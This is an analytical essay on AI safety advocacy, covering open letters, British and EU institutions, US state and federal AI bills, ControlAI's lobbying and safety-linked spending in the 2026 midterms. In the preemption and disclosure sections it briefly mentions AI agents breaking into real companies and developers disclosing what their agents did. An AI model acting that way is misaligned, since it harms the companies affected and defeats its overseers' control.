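In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no major developer paused.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. Signing was easy because the statement didn't commit anyone to doing anything, but advocates still use it. ControlAI cites it at the start of its own statement for British lawmakers, so a politician who signs can point to Nobel Prize winners and company bosses who have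 said the same.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a 2015 open letter that called for safe and beneficial AI and gathered over 8,000 signatures. It also lists conditions that help experts persuade governments, including an uncertain and prominent issue, access to decision-makers, and a coalition more united than its opponents. ChatGPT came out four months before the pause letter and made AI far more prominent than it had been in 2015, so it accounts for much of the attention in 2023. That year's letters probably had more effect on which dangers people discussed once they were paying attention.

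### The Bletchley summit and Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of the same three companies in May 2023 and soon announced an international summit on AI safety. He chose Ian Hogarth to lead a new £100 million taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had just published an essay urging a slower race towards "God-like AI". Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board.

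At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, but Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one of its own.

Sunak had other motives, such as making Britain a centre of the AI industry. Still, the British institute is one of the safety field's clearest successes, because people from the field helped to design and staff it. The institute has survived two changes of prime minister, though the government replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in 2025. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, told a committee of lawmakers that the institute believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to the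 Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He said controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20.

### Do grants to journalists change the debate?

In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) wrote that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Critics' most common example is the Tarbell Center, a Moskovitz-backed group that places fellows in newsrooms.

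The fellowship grants probably increase the amount of reporting on AI, since a newsroom gets a journalist it might not otherwise have hired. It is much harder to tell whether they change the content of the reporting, because a newspaper that accepts a fellow may already want more stories about AI, and fellows who apply may already worry about AI. A fair test would compare similar newsrooms with and without fellows, before and after the fellowships began.

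Tarbell Fellows don't always write what a safety donor might like. Frazier was a fellow in 2024, the year he wrote that the safety community's early efforts had fallen flat. One article can't settle whether donors control the coverage, but it is some evidence that they don't.

### What the public worries about

Most Americans want AI regulation, but not necessarily for the same reasons as safety researchers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% were concerned about its electricity use. In a YouGov poll from that summer, 43% were concerned that AI could end the human race. The polls used different questions, so their percentages can't be compared precisely, but the order fits the Seismic poll in which existential risk came last.

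Still, 43% is a lot of people, but respondents can say they fear extinction when a pollster mentions it and rarely think about it otherwise. They are more likely to contact politicians about a nearby data centre than about extinction.

Local votes in November 2026 support the same conclusion. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that about 33 of roughly 45 ballot measures to restrict data centres passed, mainly because of worries about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the number that passed at over 40. Whichever count is right, votes cast over bills or noise don't show what people think about superintelligence. An exit poll that asked about AI and data centres together can't separate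 the two worries either.

Advocates can gain from this anger even if they didn't cause it. A lawmaker who has promised to do something about AI needs a bill, and safety groups have bills ready. This gives the groups influence over what regulation contains, even when most of the demand for it comes from elsewhere.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which works mainly on economic policy. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

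Legislators weakened the bill that August, partly at Anthropic's request. They removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to regulators. They also stopped the attorney general from seeking damages for poor safety practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors remained opposed.

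The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill treated basic uses of a large model as strictly as high-risk ones. His first argument became less convincing a year later, when he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models and places its strictest duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue.

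| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan, published | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plans for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audits | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
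| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Four of the seven requirements survived in some form, but the bill's supporters lost every provision that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Simply counting the surviving requirements would therefore overstate the supporters' success.

SB 53 was also easier to pass because companies had less to lose. Several developers already published safety plans voluntarily, and the law mostly made that practice mandatory. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, whereas OpenAI had asked California to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with the state's rules.

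Even that duty has a large gap, because a company must follow the plan it publishes but may rewrite the plan if it explains why. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it. The law's effect will depend partly on how officials enforce it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

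### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wanted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the legislature passed a bill with that ban in June 2025. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and brought the text closer to SB 53. Safety groups kept one rule stricter than SB 53's, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version and asked for a national law.

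Illinois has since gone further than California on audits. Its law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Auditors can check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, which outsiders can't easily judge from the published document. Safety groups had wanted audits since SB 1047, and Illinois adopted the requirement within two years of its failure in California. Company opposition had also weakened, since OpenAI changed its position on AI regulation in Illinois after its employees protested.

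Connecticut's narrower 2026 law covers internal reporting of risks and protects whistleblowers at AI developers. The governor signed the wider bill containing these rules although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025 with support from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. In the bill's original form, the state would license private organisations to certify that developers had taken proper care. Certified developers would get some protection in court if someone sued them over harm, which gave companies an obvious reason to like the bill. The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient certifier, so licensing helps only if the state is willing to take licences away.

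### The European Union's rules

The European Union has stronger powers over general-purpose AI than any American state. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute was among the groups that asked for them. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in late 2023, when the French developer Mistral was lobbying against them, but the European Parliament insisted on them.

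The final law has been in force for these models since August 2025. All their developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also:

- test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce risks to society as a whole
- report serious incidents
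- protect the models against theft and tampering.

The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and require them to withdraw a model from the market. Safety researchers helped write the code of practice that explains how to comply, and Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

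Safety groups deserve only part of the credit for this. Artists and publishers wanted the copyright rules, the release of ChatGPT made the original draft look outdated, and European politicians had been regulating American technology companies for years. The safety groups' contribution is clearest in the duties about extreme risks, which few of the other groups had prioritized.

### Attempts to override the states

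American technology companies and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from passing AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Safety groups had opposed the moratorium, but so had child safety groups, trade unions and populists from both parties. Leicht calls this alliance "almost impossibly broad" in *The Flood*. Because so many other groups opposed the moratorium and only one senator voted to keep it, it would probably have failed without the safety groups.

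President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

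Political pressure also worked in Utah. A Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports and protected whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). So even transparency rules can fail in a state governed by the president's party when the White House opposes them.

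Safety groups faced their hardest choice in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would create a national version of the strongest state rules on frontier AI and increase support for the federal testing centre, but bar states from passing many AI laws for three years. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the override of state laws to school shootings and didn't discuss the draft's safety provisions. More than 200 state legislators also objected, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

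Leicht thought the groups had made a damaging bet that a better deal would come later, and he worried that the attacks would lead politicians to avoid the subject. He admitted that the draft was never likely to pass.

So far, events have favoured the groups. Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments and then introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override of state laws (Capitol Releases). The only new state duties on developers it would block are those on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stronger than the federal one. The groups' opposition was only one reason for these changes. State legislators had also objected, AI agents had broken into real companies over the summer, and Democrats had just won both houses of Congress. However, Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's November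 proposal.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

In September 2026 President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". About two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to have internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

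The accord is still a change from the president's position earlier that month, and safety groups had wanted outside audits for years. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, for Transformer, that the administration has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. We can't tell yet how independent the auditors will be. A company has much less to fear from an audit if it can replace the auditor after a bad report than if its regulator chooses the auditor.

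Congress had four main proposals for frontier AI in early December:

| Bill | Main backers | Who would check models | Strongest limit on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could cap how fast capabilities grow |
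| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A new federal department | Pause on advanced AI until rules exist, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. It could in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. They add that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Transformer receives funding from Coefficient Giving and so is not neutral, but the change since June is clear from the bills themselves.

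The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would include a pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and prison terms of up to 20 years for people who recklessly broke some of its rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both versions are in committee.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The new Congress starts in January with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it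 passed.

Anthropic is lobbying too, and safety advocates haven't always liked its proposals. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Six weeks later Dario Amodei published a much tougher outline. It would let the government block unsafe models and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

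Criticism from safety advocates may have pushed Anthropic towards the tougher position, but Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, before the draft leaked. A better test of the company's position will be which version its lobbyists support when Congress starts to vote.

### ControlAI in the British parliament

ControlAI's campaign is the best-documented case of direct lobbying by a safety group. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that in the 16 months to May 2026, about three staff held more than 160 meetings and 125 politicians signed the group's statement. Of these politicians, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. lgonza and a co-author declare a conflict of interest because they belong to an organisation that some ControlAI staff founded.

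Just under half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so around 47 people probably signed another way, such as by email or before their briefing. Some of them may have already agreed with ControlAI.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and finds it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won over 246 members of the two Westminster houses in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 signatures work out at 94 a year. But the Zero Hour figure doesn't include devolved legislatures, and without them ControlAI's rate is about 70 a year. That is still impressive for a small team that started with no contacts in parliament.

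How quickly a campaign collects names is a poor guide to whether it will change the law, though. In its campaign for what became the Climate Change Act 2008, Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, to sign a motion. Signing such a motion takes little commitment, but around 200,000 people had also written to their MPs. ControlAI has signed up about 7% of the Commons, and its British supporters have sent a little over 10,000 emails.

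The group also talks mostly to people who don't run the government. lgonza found 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The people who draft government bills therefore heard far more often from the industry than from ControlAI. This doesn't prove that companies got their way, since ministers have good reasons to meet them.

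Signing commits a politician to little, but it puts their name beside a warning about extinction, which few would have allowed in 2022. Some supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and 11 co-sponsors proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres and AI systems. The Labour peer Lord Hunt has argued for an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

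In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can get around or overpower the authorities. Defining it by capability avoids an argument about computing thresholds, but a developer might not know whether a model was illegal until after training it. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone could use to build such a system.

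More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, so this one was more likely to draw attention than to pass.

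ControlAI had more success with its request about the G20. In November Burnham said he wanted the group's members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in 2027, though he didn't propose a ban. This was a move towards ControlAI's position, but he cited the AI Security Institute, and the summer's security incidents would have worried any prime minister. The institute seems to have been the more important influence, with ControlAI helping to show him that other politicians would approve.

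### Why disclosure passes more easily than limits

American states have repeatedly enacted rules on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblowers, and Illinois has added audits. No state has banned the release of dangerous frontier models, although the legislatures of California and New York both voted to do so. The European Union is the main exception because its regulators can order a model off the market, but even there most of a developer's duties are testing, risk management and reporting.

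Disclosure costs large developers little, since many already publish safety plans, and it may help them by making smaller rivals look careless. A ban on releasing a model could cost them billions. Companies therefore fight limits on releases much harder than disclosure rules, and governors who want their investment have a reason to listen to them.

Advocates do best when they defend existing law. The 99–1 vote against the moratorium is the most lopsided result in this record, as Baumgartner and colleagues' research on lobbying would lead us to expect. It also helps that people who disagree about the risk of extinction can agree that states should keep their powers.

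Some advocates think that settling for disclosure is a mistake. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing development would do nothing to remove the danger. If he is right, a law that makes companies describe the risks they are taking achieves very little. The case for such laws is that governments need to know about risks before they can regulate them, and that incident reports could give them the evidence for stricter rules. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what their agents had done, lawmakers began to propose limits that had seemed politically impossible a year earlier.

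## What did AI safety money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

AI safety groups spent at least as much on the 2026 midterm elections as the main industry-backed network that opposed them. Their money probably helped a few allies get into Congress, mostly by helping them win primaries. Alex Bores, the candidate they spent most on, still lost. The industry's worst defeats in November resulted more from a national swing towards the Democrats than from anything safety groups paid for.

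### The two sides

Public First is a network that wants stricter rules for AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs it with the Republican Chris Stewart. It includes a non-profit and three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one that can support either. Its named donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000.

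Guardrails Alliance also campaigns for stricter rules. Shaunna Thomas founded it in June 2026 to counter the industry's super PACs, and it describes itself as a group of workers and activists. It is closer to the AI populists than to the narrow safety field, so its results are only partly evidence of that field's influence.

The opposing network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million before he withdrew a planned second donation. The network has its own Republican arm, American Mission, and Democratic arm, Think Big.

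### Donors without names

A super PAC must name its donors, but non-profits known as 501(c)(4)s don't have to. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can give to one of these non-profits, which then gives money to a super PAC. The super PAC's public filings list only the non-profit.

Public First's non-profit had moved at least $5.5 million to its super PACs in this way by April, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The non-profit's only publicly known donor at the time was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. The $5.5 million must have come from other donors. Anthropic's gift may still support election spending indirectly, because if the company pays for the non-profit's polling and events, the other donors' money is free for elections.

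Transformer pointed out the irony of Public First keeping donors secret while putting "Accountability and Transparency" at the top of its AI policy issues. Leading the Future names every donor to its super PAC, although it also finances a non-profit that keeps its other donors secret. Cohen said that Public First's arrangement "seems pretty standard". Many American political groups do the same, but voters cannot check whether the anonymous donors are worried researchers or investors who would profit from rules that hurt a competitor. The criticism is hard to dismiss as an industry attack, since Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving.

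Campaign finance reformers often see little difference between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms, including Anthropic's money. The Center objects that a few rich people are drowning out everyone else, an objection that would apply even if some of them wanted good laws.

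### Donations from employees

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to candidates. Anthropic's staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, and OpenAI's had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The Anthropic donors gave over $12,500 each on average, so there were about 70 of them. Three people gave almost a third of the total.

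Bores received $186,000 of the Anthropic employees' money, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, received more than $110,000. One person can give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, so at least 27 of the employees must have given to Bores. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI seem to work on safety, but Transformer didn't separate safety staff from their colleagues in its totals.

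These sums are tiny compared with the super PACs' budgets, but a candidate can do more with each dollar. Campaigns can spend direct donations on staff, rallies or whatever they need most, whereas a super PAC can't coordinate with the campaign and may broadcast a message the candidate dislikes. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety group, told Transformer that outside support can backfire for this reason. Anthropic's employees had also given $119,019 to a new company committee, AnthroPAC, which had not yet chosen any candidates to support.

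### How much did each side spend?

The published totals seem to contradict one another because they cover different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $48 million | Safety groups and donors, including Guardrails Alliance, in Axios's count from mid-October |
| Over $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending |
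| $140 million | The money Leading the Future said its donors had committed |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on all sides in 68 races for the House and Senate |

Public First's total is at least $15 million higher than Axios's, even though Axios's included other groups. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks largely stayed out of the general election, so late spending can explain only part of the difference.

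Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future spent $27.38 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That leaves about $23 million for Public First, well under half of the $63 million it says it spent. Of the other $40 million or so, $3 million went to a separate committee supporting Wiener. The rest probably includes some general-election spending, issue advertisements, state campaigns and running costs.

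Leading the Future's figures have a similar gap. It spent about $10 million on the general election, bringing its known spending on races to about $37 million, $17 million less than its reported total spending. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, which leaves about $66 million of the announced $140 million unaccounted for. Donors may never have paid some of that, possibly including Brockman's second $25 million.

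So by the networks' headline totals, safety advocates had at least as much money as their opponents. But both networks were small compared with the biggest spenders. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million.

### Why the win rates mislead

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won their seats (59%). Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 (85%) had won when Bloomberg counted them in an article carried by NDTV Profit. Two of the 48 races were still undecided, so that rate could rise to 90%. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the industry's money worked better.

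Leading the Future did better mainly because it chose safer candidates. Most of its general-election money went to people who were likely to win anyway. Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, calls this the "back the winners" strategy in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). She thinks the groups use it to buy or reward loyalty and to make their win rates look better.

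Her example from 2024 shows how much a group can gain from this. The crypto group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates. Forecasters gave 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning and another five at least a 75% chance. Even if the endorsements had no effect and the other seven candidates had no chance at all, the group could expect at least:

27 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.75 = about 28 wins, or 72%

We would need to subtract such expected wins from both AI networks' totals. Public First's rate covers only 17 candidates, so a single result changes it by six percentage points.

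AI and crypto groups' success rate is also much lower when measured in dollars instead of candidates. They got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, according to White's *Election results*. But 28% of their primary money went to the losing side, because they lost some of their most expensive contests.

### The New York primary

The AI groups' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for the open congressional seat in New York's 12th district. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Sledge found a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million in official records, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

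The safety side spent nearly twice as much and still lost, so its money couldn't guarantee a win. It is harder to say whether Leading the Future's money defeated Bores. He might have lost even without any outside spending, or won if neither network had taken part. The attacks brought him money from people who wanted to answer them, while Public First's support let his opponents say he was beholden to billionaires.

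Leading the Future also gained less from the result than it might have hoped, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. The result kept someone who had already written an AI law out of Congress, but it did not give the seat to an opponent of regulation. The network may have cared more about warning other legislators, but its part in the defeat also mobilised safety advocates. In October Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

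### The South Carolina Senate race

The industry's side also lost in South Carolina, where American Mission and a newer super PAC, Building the Future, supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. They spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan, though other counts are about $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

Andrews had called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". In her victory speech, Andrews promised that local people would make decisions about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies in Washington, D.C." (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*). The industry's donations may have hurt Graham by making the nickname more believable.

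They may also have helped her a little. Building the Future joined the race only in its final weeks, as the seat began to look vulnerable, so Graham may have received the money because she was already in trouble. The result shows only that the money wasn't enough. We also can't learn much from the race about what safety money can do. Carson concluded from it that "being pro-data center can't help you", which is about voters' opinions, not Public First's spending.

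### Races where safety money may have mattered

Money is more likely to decide a primary than a general election, because voters can't choose between the candidates by party and may know little about them. A modest sum is also more likely to change the winner in a close race. The table lists some other races where AI groups spent money, using figures from White, Stan, Miller and colleagues, and UA.News.

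| Race | Spending for stricter rules | Spending by Leading the Future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, Democratic primary | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | None listed | Foushee won |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans | None listed | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| California, 34th district | Over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 for his opponent | None listed | Gomez lost |
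| Montana, 1st district | Over $1 million against the Republican Aaron Flint | $590,428 for Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000 against the Republican Laurie Buckhout | $509,000 for Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for the Republican Rhett Marques in the primary | None listed | Marques lost in November |

Foushee's primary is probably Public First's best claim to have changed a result. She narrowly beat another Democrat, so the national swing to her party can't explain her win. It is less clear that her victory made AI safer. She co-chairs a commission on AI for House Democrats and has promised to demand federal transparency rules, but her challenger was a progressive who might well have voted for similar ones. A reader of Transformer complained that Public First was alienating potential allies on the left by intervening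 in such primaries, and was funding Trump-supporting conservatives who had no real commitment to AI safety.

Guardrails Alliance paid for the campaigns against Gomez, Flint and Buckhout, and all three lost. Flint and Buckhout were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so they might have lost anyway. Gomez is a Democrat, and his race was still too close to call the day after the election, so it is more plausible that $1.3 million mattered there.

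Rutinel's victory matters more for AI policy because he wrote Colorado's AI law. In his primary, he had $977,000 in support from a super PAC that campaigns mainly on AI regulation and is funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. He then unseated a Republican in a swing district, though he might have won without the help. Wiener also won, so Congress will have two members who have already got major AI bills through a state legislature.

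Several Republicans backed by Public First lost. Most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which network had backed them, which suggests that party mattered more than either network's money.

### The Democratic wave

The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* calls the Democrats' victory their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. The landslide makes the industry's defeats look more like voters rejecting AI than they may have been.

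White found that AI and crypto super PACs were on the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races with a known result, and had spent $74.7 million on those nine. About $64 million of that was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race, which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won. The AI spending in her list of losses adds up to about $7 million.

Her tally also combines AI groups that wanted opposite laws. She counts Marques's defeat in Alabama as a loss for AI and crypto money, although the AI money came from Public First. In all nine losses, the super PACs had supported the Republican, so the tally would look much the same if voters had turned against Trump's party for reasons unrelated to AI or crypto.

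There is good evidence that voters had turned against the Republicans for other reasons. CBS News (2026) blames the party's losses on the same economic issues that helped Trump win in 2024. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reports that Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, put the war with Iran and its effects at home among voters' top concerns. He thought the party's association with "runaway AI" also hurt it.

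### Did anger about data centres change votes?

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Some 76% would oppose a new one in their own community. Taken literally, the first two figures mean data centres were important to 56% of voters, which would make them one of the largest influences on the election.

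As with extinction risk, though, people may call an issue important mainly because a pollster has named it. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which AI and data centres came 19th among voters' issues. The article's argument comes from Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group and would like politicians to believe that attacking the industry wins few votes. But the ranking agrees with the exit polls, where the economy and the state of democracy were the most common top concerns.

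A better test is whether opponents of data centres voted differently from similar people who didn't mind them. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults in August that comes close to this. Among those who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics.

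This is some evidence that the issue helped Democrats, but dislike of Trump could have caused both opinions. He had loudly praised data centres, so people who were losing patience with him may have turned against data centres as well as his party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

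A race in New Jersey shows why it is hard to separate these causes. The Republican Jeff Van Drew won his district by 17 points in 2024 and lost it by three in 2026, after supporting an unpopular data centre there. His opponent, Zack Mullock, did best in the county with the data centre, but told The New Republic that he wasn't sure how much the issue had helped him win. Voters had most often asked him whether he would be a decent human being, and then about the cost of living.

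Even if data centres changed many votes, safety groups didn't create most of the anger. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage and 15% their quality of life, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its makers.

### Can campaign money frighten legislators?

Election results may not show whether the money achieved its main purpose. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the technology industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

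Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even with 56 senators who all support a bill, the Democrats would need four Republicans. A network that makes a few senators nervous could therefore stop a law that most of Congress wants, even after a bad election.

The threat works only while legislators believe it. Crypto donors boasted in 2024 that opposing their industry could end a career, but Brown has now returned to the Senate despite the $64 million they spent against him. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. Jacquez works for a progressive group that wants this to be true, but the South Carolina result gives Republicans a reason to agree with him.

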